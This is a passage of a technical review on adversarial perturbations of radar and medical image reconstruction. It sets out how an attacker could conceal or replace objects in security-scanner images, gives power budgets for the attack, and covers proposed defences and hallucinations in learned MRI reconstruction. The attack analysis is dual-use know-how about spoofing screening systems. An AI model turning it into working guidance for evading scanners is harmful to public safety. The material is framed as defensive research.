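In the test bed, a single-antenna radar scanned objects about 23 centimetres away while a second radar near the object acted as the attacker. Dorje and colleagues recorded more than 312,500 clean signals from over ten objects, plus about 40,000 attack signals. They simulated the attacks from these recordings because low-cost radars cannot coordinate closely enough for a live attack and a single scan can take hours. The objects, echoes and noise are real, but the attacker's perfect control over e is an assumption.

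For each attack, the team chose a target image t and searched for the e that minimises

‖f(Ax + e + noise) − t‖² + λ‖e‖²,

where λ sets the price of power. They assumed that the attacker knows the device, the algorithm and the received signal. In the concealment attack, t is a blank image. In the replacement attack, it shows a different object. Each figure is the average of 100 trials, with ten objects and ten target images each, so it depends on only ten different objects.

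Five of the ten algorithms are classical. Back-projection, range migration and matched filtering use closely related formulas, a lightweight method reconstructs the image iteratively, and sparse reconstruction penalises images with many non-zero values. The other five are learned: the unrolled network RMIST, a vision transformer, and the U-Net-based networks Deep2S, Deep2SP+ and CV-Deep2S.

The table shows the results with the attack's power limited to a tenth of the sensing power. "Clean" is the structural similarity (SSIM) between the attacked image and the image that the same algorithm produces without an attack, and "target" is the similarity between the attacked image and the attacker's target image.

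| Algorithm | Concealment: clean | Concealment: target | Replacement: clean | Replacement: target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back-projection | 0.08 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| Lightweight iterative | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Range migration | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| Matched filtering | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| Sparse reconstruction | 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| RMIST (unrolled) | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
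| Vision transformer | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Deep2S | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Deep2SP+ | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| CV-Deep2S | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.76 |

Back-projection and sparse reconstruction returned the attacker's image almost exactly. This is consistent with the stability guarantee for sparse reconstruction, which allows an error proportional to ε, because here e can have a larger norm than the whole echo.

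The learned methods mostly stayed closer to their clean images, but the two groups overlap. Under the concealment attack, range migration's output was as similar to its clean image as to the blank one. Under the replacement attack, the vision transformer's output was closer to the attacker's image (PSNR 25.0 dB) than to the clean one (19.6 dB). Deep2SP+ had about the same PSNR against both.

Dorje and colleagues also tested random signals, which require no search, at ten times the sensing power. These signals destroyed the images produced by every algorithm. In practice, this attack would be a cruder threat than replacement, since security staff would probably notice an image without a passenger in it.

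### Are the learned methods more robust?

Dorje and colleagues conclude that learned algorithms are more robust than classical ones. Without a power limit, concealment attacks needed an average of 4.6 times the sensing power against the learned methods and 0.23 times against the classical ones. Replacement attacks needed an average of 1.5 and 0.38 times, respectively. This is the opposite of the low-dose CT results, where every network did worse under attack than total variation. At least three explanations other than greater robustness fit the radar data.

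All five networks learned from simulated data. Dorje and colleagues trained RMIST and the vision transformer on their own simulated dataset, and they report that the three U-Net models work on simulated data but not on real measurements. The similarity scores compare each attacked image with the same network's output without the attack, rather than with the real object. A network whose output changes little when its input changes would score well even if its images were poor without an attack.

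Another possibility is that the networks can produce only a limited range of images. Under the random attack, classical outputs had a PSNR of 1 to 9 dB against their clean images, while the learned outputs had 12 to 15 dB. A linear method's output grows in proportion to its input, but a network trained on images of normal brightness may not produce anything much brighter. This would limit the measured error even if the image were badly distorted, and the learned methods had an SSIM of only 0.08 to 0.32. A limited range would also explain why the networks often failed to match the attacker's image even with unlimited power. Under the concealment attack, the three U-Net models reached an SSIM of only 0.34 to 0.51 with the blank target.

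The most serious alternative explanation is that the search for e worked less well on the networks. As in the impossibility proofs, the perturbation e = A(x′ − x) makes every reconstruction map return the image it would return for a different scene x′. The power of this perturbation depends on the two scenes and not on the map. Back-projection gives an estimate of that power, because the search there replaced the object almost perfectly with an average of 0.096 times the sensing power. On the networks, the search used 1.2 to 2.2 times the sensing power and still came less close to the target. The search seems to have found perturbations more than ten times as powerful as one that would have worked better.

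The classical methods provide similar evidence. Range migration quickly computes nearly the same image as back-projection, so cancelling the echo should need an attack power of about 0.06 there too. The search used 0.45 and left a less blank image. The power an attack needed therefore partly reflects how hard it was to optimise through each algorithm. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found the same problem in many defences for image classifiers.

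This argument assumes that every algorithm received the same kind of measurements and that each network could produce its target image. A network that rescales its input to a fixed range, for example, would magnify whatever remained after the echo was cancelled, which really would make concealment harder. Dorje and colleagues could settle this without gradients by adding the difference between the recorded measurements of two objects to the data and checking what each network returns. Until then, the results show that learned methods are harder to attack with a gradient search, but not that they withstand the worst perturbation.

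### False scenes that fit the measurements

No improvement to the reconstruction map can remove a perturbation of the form A(x′ − x) if x′ is a plausible scene. In the two-pixel example with A = diag(1, 0.1), suppose the second pixel is bright only when a passenger carries a hidden object. If the attacker adds (0, −0.4) to the measurements of the scene (3, 4), the radar receives the same measurements as it would from (3, 0), the scene without the object. Any map that reconstructs (3, 0) correctly therefore misses the object. The two-image lower bound already implies an error on one of the scenes at half this perturbation budget, and at the full budget the attacker can make either scene look like the other.

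Adversarial training would not help here. Suppose one passenger in a thousand carries the object and always cancels its echo. The measurements (3, 0) then come from an empty scene 999 times out of 1,000, and the estimate that minimizes the average squared error for the second pixel is 0.004. A more cautious network could show the object whenever an attacker might be hiding it, but at this budget that includes every empty scene, so every passenger would trigger an alarm.

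The best robust linear denoiser returns zero once the perturbation can cancel the whole image, which is exactly what an attacker who wants a blank image is after. Dorje and colleagues suggest reconstruction that explicitly models adversarial perturbations, similar to adversarial training. Such training might still help when the perturbation budget is well below the energy of the echo, but they did not try it.

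Robust reconstruction can remove the part of e that no plausible scene could produce. For instance, if two readings of the same quantity must agree, it can discard any difference between them. An attacker with limited power has little reason to put any of it into that part, but signals from other transmitters are not designed to avoid it, so they contain a great deal of it.

### Removing ordinary interference

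Radars increasingly share their frequencies with mobile networks, whose signals reach the receiver by accident. Johnston, Li and colleagues (2020), in *ADMM-Net for Communication Interference Removal in Stepped-Frequency Radar*, designed an unrolled network that removes such signals while it reconstructs the image. Their measurement model is y = Ax + b + noise, where b is the interference. The radar changes its frequency from pulse to pulse, and much of the spectrum is idle at any moment, so b is zero for most measurements. The image is also sparse, since it contains only a few reflecting objects. The classical approach therefore estimates both together by minimising

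‖y − Ax − b‖² + λ₁‖x‖₁ + λ₂‖b‖₁.

The last term lets the algorithm treat a few measurements as interference, for a penalty, instead of fitting them with false objects in the image.

The network imitates five to nine iterations of a standard solver for this problem and learns the matrices, thresholds and step sizes of each iteration. Johnston and colleagues trained it on 4.5 million random examples from a small simulated radar with 64 measurements and 150 possible object positions. In most tests the interference affected a quarter of the measurements and had as much energy as the echoes.

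When the test conditions matched the training conditions, the network's error was at least 2 dB lower than that of the classical solvers in every scenario, and about 4 dB lower in heavier noise. The network was also 50 to 80 times faster than the solver it imitates. In one example with two neighbouring objects, the error energy was 34% of the true signal's energy when the classical method ignored interference, 6% when it also estimated b, and 1.4% with the network.

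Relative to the echo, these perturbations are about as large as those of Dorje and colleagues, yet the network could remove most of them. The network's ability to remove a perturbation depends on whether it resembles an echo. A false scene generally changes the measurements at most antenna positions and fits the data perfectly with b = 0, so the penalty on b does not suppress it.

The networks were trained on random interference, without a search for the sparse interference that would do the most damage. This is closer to jittering than to adversarial training, and it has a similar weakness, since networks trained for one level of noise or interference did worse at other levels. Training on a random mixture of levels made the network more tolerant but reduced accuracy by about 1 dB.

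Other networks also treat interference as accidental. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Meets Synthetic Aperture Radar* (2024) describes an encoder-decoder network that suppresses interference in the reconstructed image. The network in *RDAnet* (Rittenbach and Walters, 2020) forms images directly from the raw echoes of a European research satellite, after training on 33,641 pairs of echoes and images of Alaska. Rittenbach and Walters suggest adding layers trained to reduce the effect of jamming, but they did not build or test them.

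### Defences outside the reconstruction step

Dorje and colleagues propose changing the radar itself to prevent an attacker from producing a convincing e: authenticating or randomising the waveform, checking for inconsistent echoes across antenna positions, and comparing measurements from several sensors. They tested none of these defences, and no later study appears to have tested them on close-range imaging radars.

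Randomisation makes the forward operator A unpredictable, so an attacker cannot compute the perturbation e = A(x′ − x) needed to produce a false scene. Suppose the radar secretly multiplies each transmission by +1 or −1 at random and undoes the sign in the receiver. In the two-pixel example, an attacker who adds −0.4 to the second measurement then cancels the object's echo half of the time and doubles it the other half. If the radar repeats the measurement 20 times with new signs, the attacker has less than a one-in-a-million chance of guessing them all. Averaging the repetitions reduces the typical perturbation from 0.4 to 0.4/√20 ≈ 0.09. The attack then acts like random noise, which jittering and interference removal can handle.

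More elaborate versions already exist for radars that combine communication and sensing. *A Secure ISAC Waveform Design Framework via Random Frequency and PRI Agility* (2025) randomises the starting time and carrier frequency of every pulse, mainly against eavesdroppers. *Next-Generation MIMO Transceivers for Integrated Sensing and Communications* (2025) describes a waveform that varies its frequency structure between transmissions so that attackers can't easily replicate it. Other designs hop between frequencies to avoid spoofing, according to *Integrating Communication, Sensing, and Security* (2025).

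An attacker doesn't always need to know the radar's exact motion beforehand. Calatrava and colleagues describe attacks on close-range imaging radars in which several receivers intercept the signal and locate the radar. A jammer that records and replays each pulse doesn't have to predict it either, but the copy arrives late, and each nanosecond of delay makes the false object appear about 15 centimetres further away. At a distance of 23 centimetres, this delay would be a serious obstacle, provided the rest of the pulse is unpredictable too.

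Authentication tests whether a signal comes from the radar's own transmitter. For example, the radar could stop transmitting at random moments. The scene then returns no echo, so the receiver measures only e plus noise, and a continuous attack can be detected. An attacker who reacts fast enough to each transmission could stop transmitting at those moments too.

Using several receivers makes a false scene harder to build because the attacker must match more measurements. Suppose two receivers both measure the second pixel with a weight of 0.1, and the attacker's signal reaches the second receiver at half the strength it has at the first. If the attacker adds −0.4 at the first receiver and therefore −0.2 at the second, the readings change from 0.4 and 0.4 to 0 and 0.2, which correspond to pixel values of 0 and 2. No scene fits both readings, so the system can raise an alarm. Calatrava and colleagues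 review a large literature on detecting and suppressing false targets with separate receivers. They also describe attackers who coordinate several transmitters, which could make the readings consistent again.

For this reason, some commercial scanners may already be harder to attack than the test bed. Microwave Journal's *mmWave and UWB Security Screening Systems* describes airport scanners from Rohde & Schwarz that use many transmitters and receivers and collect data within milliseconds. The attack simulations modeled a single moving antenna, so they do not show how much power or coordination attacking such a scanner would require.

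### Adversarial training of radar target classifiers

Radar researchers mostly use adversarial training after reconstruction, to train classifiers that identify the object in a finished image. The standard test data are MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten types of military vehicle. Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, train classifiers on images altered by projected gradient ascent, which can change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels, the usual limit for photographs. They then remove parts of the network so that it runs on small hardware, making it up to 18.3 times smaller without losing robustness. *Analyzing the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep SAR Classification Models* (2025) fine-tunes five ordinary classifiers in a similar way and compares them under six attacks.

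Such training starts after the reconstruction and covers only small changes to the reconstructed image. If an attacker replaces the object in the measurements, the classifier receives a clear image of a different object, and the attacker succeeds if the classifier names that object correctly. A limit on pixel changes also gives little information about power, because the size of e needed to produce a given change in the image depends on the reconstruction map and the forward operator.

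Training against small pixel changes also protects poorly against other changes to the image. In *SRAW-Attack*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) attacked a radar classifier before and after adversarial training. Training reduced the success rate of projected gradient ascent from 79% to 48%. Their own attack slightly warps the image, mostly in the background around the vehicle, and its success rate fell only from 82% to 63%. Randomised smoothing helped less, leaving the two success rates at 77% and 80%. The team acknowledges that producing such a warp with a real radar signal remains difficult.

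Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*, restrict the attack to changes that physical objects could cause. They add a few artificial reflectors to the scene and use a standard physical model to compute each one's radar response from its position, strength, length and orientation. They then form the image from that response. In the notation used here, the perturbation is e = Ad, where d contains only a few reflectors. On average over eight classifiers, one reflector changed 53.7% of predictions and three changed 87.2%.

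Adversarial training with pixel perturbations gave almost no protection against these reflectors. Training on the reflectors raised accuracy under the attack by more than 40% on average for a classifier designed for radar images. Pixel perturbations are small independent changes to all pixels, which do not resemble the few bright reflections and surrounding side lobes (faint streaks) that the attack adds. As in the other classifier studies, Peng and colleagues left the reconstruction step unchanged.

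## Evidence from medical scans without an attacker

Unlike radars, hospital scanners rarely face an attacker. Their errors come mostly from noise, movement, unusual anatomy, differences between scanners and missing data, so worst-case training is worthwhile in hospitals only if it also reduces these errors. In the most direct test so far, it produced large gains on artificial details and almost none on real lesions.

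### False structures in ordinary scans

*Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider et al., 2020) describes errors that networks made on brain scans nobody had perturbed. The organisers deleted three quarters or seven eighths of the Fourier samples from complete scans, and eight teams reconstructed the images. In a third track, teams that had trained only on Siemens data reconstructed scans from GE and Philips machines with three quarters of the samples deleted. For each track, six radiologists compared the three submissions with the highest SSIM against the complete scans on six cases.

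The radiologists found several false structures. One network drew a vessel that did not exist, possibly because surgical staples had disturbed the magnetic field. At eightfold acceleration, another network added a bright line that looked like a cleft filled with cerebrospinal fluid. A third added a false groove or vessel to the surface of the brain. Some networks also made an abnormality look like normal anatomy. The images with these errors had high SSIM scores. Several radiologists said that none of the eightfold images or those from the other manufacturers' scanners would be acceptable in practice.

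Similar errors occur in clinics. In *Hallucinations in medical devices*, Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025), a team at the US Food and Drug Administration, cite a clinical report of a learned reconstruction that inserted a false cartilage defect into a joint scan. They define a hallucination as a plausible error, which is impactful if it makes the device worse at its task and benign otherwise. Streaks from missing CT angles are not hallucinations, because a radiologist recognises them and knows their cause. Plausibility depends on the observer, so an error that fools a patient may be obvious to a doctor. Granstedt and colleagues argue that a device with fewer harmful errors could still lead to worse care if those errors are more plausible, since existing safeguards rely on clinicians noticing errors.

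### Measuring hallucinations

Scores for the whole image are nearly blind to such errors. Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, calculate how little a lost lesion matters to them. If a lesion fills a fraction f of the brain, and the mean squared error there is r times the error elsewhere, the PSNR falls by

10 log₁₀(1 + f(r − 1)) decibels.

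A small stroke of 100 cubic millimetres, nearly 6 millimetres across, fills about 0.007% of a 1.4-litre brain. Even with r = 100, erasing it lowers the PSNR by only 0.03 dB. Mai and colleagues also reviewed 263 studies of brain MRI reconstruction and found only 18 that recorded both an image score and a radiologist's assessment of the same data. They relied largely on titles and abstracts, so the true number may be higher.

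Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, compare small patches instead. For each patch of the reconstruction and the matching patch of a complete reference scan, they compute the Fourier transforms F and G. They then correlate the two at each spatial frequency q:

FRC(q) = Σ F·G* / √(Σ|F|² · Σ|G|²).

The sums run over all Fourier coefficients with frequency q, and G* is the complex conjugate of G. Identical patches have a correlation of 1 at every frequency. In practice the correlation falls at high frequencies, which carry fine detail and where noise dominates. The method flags a patch if the correlation drops below a set level before a cut-off frequency, within the range that the reconstruction should have recovered. Kc and colleagues set the cut-off using hallucinations that experts had marked or that imaging theory had identified.

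One test used a network that sharpens low-resolution CT images and had been trained on images from a smooth reconstruction filter. The method flagged 3.7% of patches when the test images came from the same filter and 6.5% when they came from a sharper one. A newer network had a higher PSNR in both cases, but the method flagged more of its patches (4.2% and 7.5%). On four children's brain scans at threefold MRI acceleration, the method flagged 21.9% of patches from a U-Net trained on adults and 21.4% from total variation reconstruction.

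These tests are small, and all the CT images came from one patient, who also supplied the images for setting the cut-off. A flagged patch is only a possible error, and the method missed some errors visible to the eye. The method also needs a complete reference scan, so it can test software before use but cannot check an accelerated scan of a new patient.

### Regulators' tests of reconstruction software

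*Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the FDA has authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, most of them for radiology. Some reconstruct or enhance images. The FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices* includes both the patch comparison of Kc and colleagues and LCD-CT, a test for CT software. LCD-CT uses scans of a phantom, a manufactured object with faint targets at known positions. An algorithm that stands in for a human reader measures how detectable the targets are.

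PEER (2025), a US advocacy group for public employees, filed a complaint on behalf of an FDA scientist, alleging that that algorithm is unfalsifiable and unreliable. PEER wants the tool removed from the FDA's *Regulatory Science Tools Catalog*, according to the FDA (2026). The FDA notes in the catalog that it has not evaluated whether the tools suit any specific use.

According to a record summarised by Innolitics, a medical-device consultancy, the manufacturer of one authorised CT reconstruction product measured noise, resolution and the visibility of faint targets on phantoms. In one study, two radiologists rated images from 80 past cases, and another study compared 20 low-dose scans with 20 standard ones. There was no clinical trial. An FDA study with simulated phantoms found preliminary evidence that learned noise removal performs differently on children and adults.

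None of these tests searches for a harmful perturbation. Granstedt and colleagues would not rely on such a search because it can show that a network is unstable, but not whether the resulting error would look plausible to a doctor. They prefer to measure performance on medical tasks, such as detecting a lesion.

### Training on details that a network loses

*Adversarial Robust Training of Deep Learning MRI Reconstruction Models*, by Calivá, Cheng and colleagues, combines a worst-case search with a medical task. The team wanted to know why networks lose small abnormalities in accelerated knee scans. Training might help if the scan recorded the abnormality and the network suppressed it as something faint and rare, but no training can reliably restore an abnormality that the scan never recorded.

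The team therefore searched for small details that a network fails to reconstruct. Each detail d consisted of ten connected pixels. For every image, the search tried eleven random shapes at random positions near the centre and kept the one with the largest error

‖T(f(A(x + d)) − (x + d))‖² / ‖T(x + d)‖²,

where T keeps only the detail and the pixels within five pixels of its border. They counted a detail as lost if this error exceeded 0.25. Antun and colleagues had chosen their added symbols by hand, whereas this search looks for details that the network handles badly.

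The search differs from ordinary adversarial training in what the network should return. In the robust risk, the perturbation e is a disturbance, so the correct answer is still x. Here the detail d is part of the object, so the correct answer is x + d. When a disturbance and a real change in the object look the same in the measurements, as in the linear analysis, ordinary adversarial training teaches the network to ignore the change, which could mean missing a lesion. Calivá and colleagues instead teach it to show the change.

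They tested a U-Net and I-RIM, a recurrent network that had won the single-coil part of the 2019 fastMRI challenge. They continued training each network on a mix of ordinary images and images containing the worst detail the search found, giving extra weight to errors at the detail. For comparison, they trained other copies with the extra weight on real lesions that a radiologist had marked. The table shows the share of validation images in which the search found a detail that the network lost.

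| Network and acceleration | Ordinary training | Trained on synthetic details | Trained on real lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, fourfold | 88.9% | 3.4% | 88.1% |
| U-Net, eightfold | 93.0% | 13.4% | 93.0% |
| I-RIM, fourfold | 10.6% | 0.01% | 17.4% |
| I-RIM, eightfold | 91.0% | 2.9% | 92.8% |

Training on synthetic details nearly eliminated these failures at fourfold acceleration and hardly changed overall image quality. More than 99% of the details left a trace in the accelerated data, and the strength of the trace correlated only weakly with the error (−0.14). Missing data therefore cannot fully explain the failures.

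The validation images contained 157 real lesions, mostly defects of the cartilage, bone marrow and menisci, with a few cysts. The next table gives the average squared error inside the radiologist's boxes, relative to the energy of the true image in the same boxes.

| Network and acceleration | Ordinary training | Trained on synthetic details | Trained on real lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, fourfold | 0.0521 | 0.0528 | 0.0544 |
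| U-Net, eightfold | 0.0923 | 0.0910 | 0.0885 |
| I-RIM, fourfold | 0.0465 | 0.0457 | 0.0423 |
| I-RIM, eightfold | 0.0709 | 0.0711 | 0.0642 |

Training on synthetic details changed the error on real lesions by less than 2%, lowering it in two cases and raising it in two. Training on real lesions lowered I-RIM's error by about 9% at both accelerations, and the gains were significant for most types of lesion. The U-Net improved at eightfold acceleration but got worse at fourfold.

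Calivá and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise lesions in small image patches. Their abstract reports a 4.8% reduction in false negatives, which matches the relative change for the U-Net at fourfold acceleration. In that case, the share of abnormal patches that the classifier missed fell by half a percentage point, from 10.26% to 9.77%, and the difference was not statistically significant. When I-RIM was trained on synthetic details, the classifier missed slightly more abnormal patches in its reconstructions, at both accelerations and both patch sizes. The classifier is a crude measure, since with the smaller patches it missed more lesions in the complete scans (13.9%) than in the fourfold reconstructions.

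Calivá and colleagues think that the synthetic details were too unlike real lesions, and suggest using more realistic ones. Another possible reason is that few real lesions had vanished in the first place. The average error in the marked boxes was 0.05 to 0.09, far below the 0.25 that counted as a lost detail. But the boxes also contain healthy tissue, which could hide the loss of a small lesion. One radiologist looked at the reconstructions and saw only slight improvements.

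### Realistic noise and small rotations

In *Adversarial Robustness of MR Image Reconstruction under Realistic Perturbations*, Morshuis, Gatidis and colleagues (2022) used the usual kind of attack but limited it to disturbances that an MRI scan might contain. They tested a U-Net and a VarNet, both smaller than the published versions, on fastMRI knee scans. They did not train either network adversarially, so the study shows how harmful such disturbances can be but not whether adversarial training would help.

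Their noise attack could change the measurements of each receiver coil by up to 2.5% of their norm, which is similar in magnitude to the random noise in the scans. The search targeted only the error inside boxes that marked a known abnormality. In one eightfold accelerated scan of a mildly sprained ligament, a perturbation of 2% made the ligament look thick and swollen in the U-Net's image, as after an acute injury. The VarNet's image could have led to a diagnosis of an old tear. The same perturbation was barely visible when added to the complete data. The marked region changed much less when the search targeted the whole image, which may be why Genzel and colleagues had found such regions largely unaffected.

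In the other attack, Morshuis and colleagues simulated a patient lying at a slight angle. They rotated the scan data by up to 5° in steps of 0.1°, reconstructed the image and rotated it back. At the worst angle in one example, −4.9°, the sprained ligament looked so blurry that a doctor might have suspected a tear. A complete scan at the same angle showed no such effect. On average, rotations did less damage than noise attacks.

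In an ordinary scan, random noise rarely points in a harmful direction, but a patient can easily lie at a harmful angle by chance because a rotation is a single number. If patients' angles varied evenly between −5° and 5°, a harmful range one degree wide would affect one scan in ten. Morshuis and colleagues found substantial losses of quality over a range of angles.

### The worst case as a stand-in for natural errors

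The main argument for using worst cases is that rare errors are hard to find by waiting for them. To show with 95% confidence that an error affects fewer than one scan in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 scans without that error, each checked against a complete scan. A search for worst cases can find a failure in minutes, and the network can then be trained on it. If a network's worst error is small for disturbances up to a given size, its error is also small for every natural disturbance up to that size. Granstedt and colleagues note that researchers have linked instability to hallucinations in image reconstruction, image generation and language models. Gottschling and colleagues proved that harmful perturbations can have a probability above zero.

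How well the worst case represents ordinary noise depends on how many directions the reconstruction map amplifies. Suppose a linear map has amplification factors b_i, and noise of total energy ε² is spread evenly over all directions. The noise adds an average squared error of ε² times the mean of b_i², while the worst perturbation of the same size adds ε² times the maximum. With 10,000 directions, one of which has a factor of 10 and the rest a factor of 1, the worst case is 100ε² and the average is 1.01ε². Removing that one weakness makes almost no difference to ordinary scans. If half of the directions have a factor of 10, the average is 50.5ε², so reducing the amplification improves ordinary scans too. In that case the problem also shows up under random noise, so jittering can address it with much less computation.

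Many natural changes are also too large for a perturbation budget. GE's raw data lacked some samples that the Siemens data contained, and this difference alone can lower a network's SSIM by 0.1 to 0.4 if engineers do not adjust for it. A rotation of 5° moves a point 100 pixels from the centre by almost nine pixels. Raising the budget would not solve this, because the correct image changes along with the measurements. If the patient lies at an angle or has a lesion, the network should show the rotated knee or the lesion, but minimizing the robust risk trains it to return the original image.

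Designers can instead search over changes to the object and adjust the target image to match, as Calivá and colleagues did with synthetic details. The benefit depended heavily on which changes they trained on. Training on synthetic details hardly helped with real lesions, and training on real lesions left the networks at least as vulnerable to synthetic details as before.

Stability also does not address errors caused by missing data. Total variation has a stability guarantee for suitable images, yet Kc and colleagues' method flagged about as many patches in its reconstructions as in the U-Net's. The sample is very small, and the method also flags oversmoothing, a common fault of total variation. The result is still consistent with the proofs that a stable method can hallucinate.

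The worst-case explanation only partly fits the false structures in the fastMRI challenge. Metal staples systematically alter the measurements near them, which the assumed forward operator does not model, and the scans from other manufacturers differed as a whole from the training data. Muckley and colleagues did not test what caused the individual errors, so sensitivity to noise may have contributed. Buğday and colleagues, who drew false lines into MRI scans, suggest that adversarial training could make hallucinations less common, but they did not train a network to test this.

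### What observation can establish

Comparing diagnoses comes closest to the clinical question. Mai and colleagues describe a study in which 66 patients had both a ten-minute brain scan and a two-minute scan with learned reconstruction. Two neuroradiologists agreed on the main diagnosis in 65 cases. In the remaining case, a tiny spot that might have been a stroke was harder to see on the fast scan. The fast scan also used thicker slices, so the reconstruction may not have been the cause. One disagreement in 66 is compatible with a true disagreement rate from well below 0.1% to about 8%. Even if none of the 80 cases behind the CT product had contained a particular error, that error's true rate could still be almost 4%.

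Some lesions are missing from the tests. Mai and colleagues found that none of the datasets named in their review covers acute stroke or bleeding in the brain.

The fastMRI organisers deleted samples from complete scans, so each reconstruction could be checked for false structures against the complete scan. The radiologists saw only 18 cases, which a neuroradiologist had selected to cover many conditions, so their findings show that these errors occur but not how often. In routine use there is no complete scan for comparison, so a plausible false structure may go unnoticed, and clinical reports will tend to undercount hallucinations.

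The cause of a false structure also cannot be identified from the structure alone. Kc and colleagues used an earlier method that splits the reconstruction error into two maps, one for the null space and one for the part of the image that the scanner measured. Adversarial training could reduce only the errors in the measured part. The method needs the full forward operator, which outside researchers often do not have, and computing the operator's singular value decomposition can take too much memory for large scans.

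With these maps, researchers could compare two copies of a network, one trained adversarially and one trained with tuned jittering, on ordinary scans from several manufacturers' machines. Radiologists could count the false and missing structures in each image without knowing which copy produced it. None of the studies described here made that comparison.
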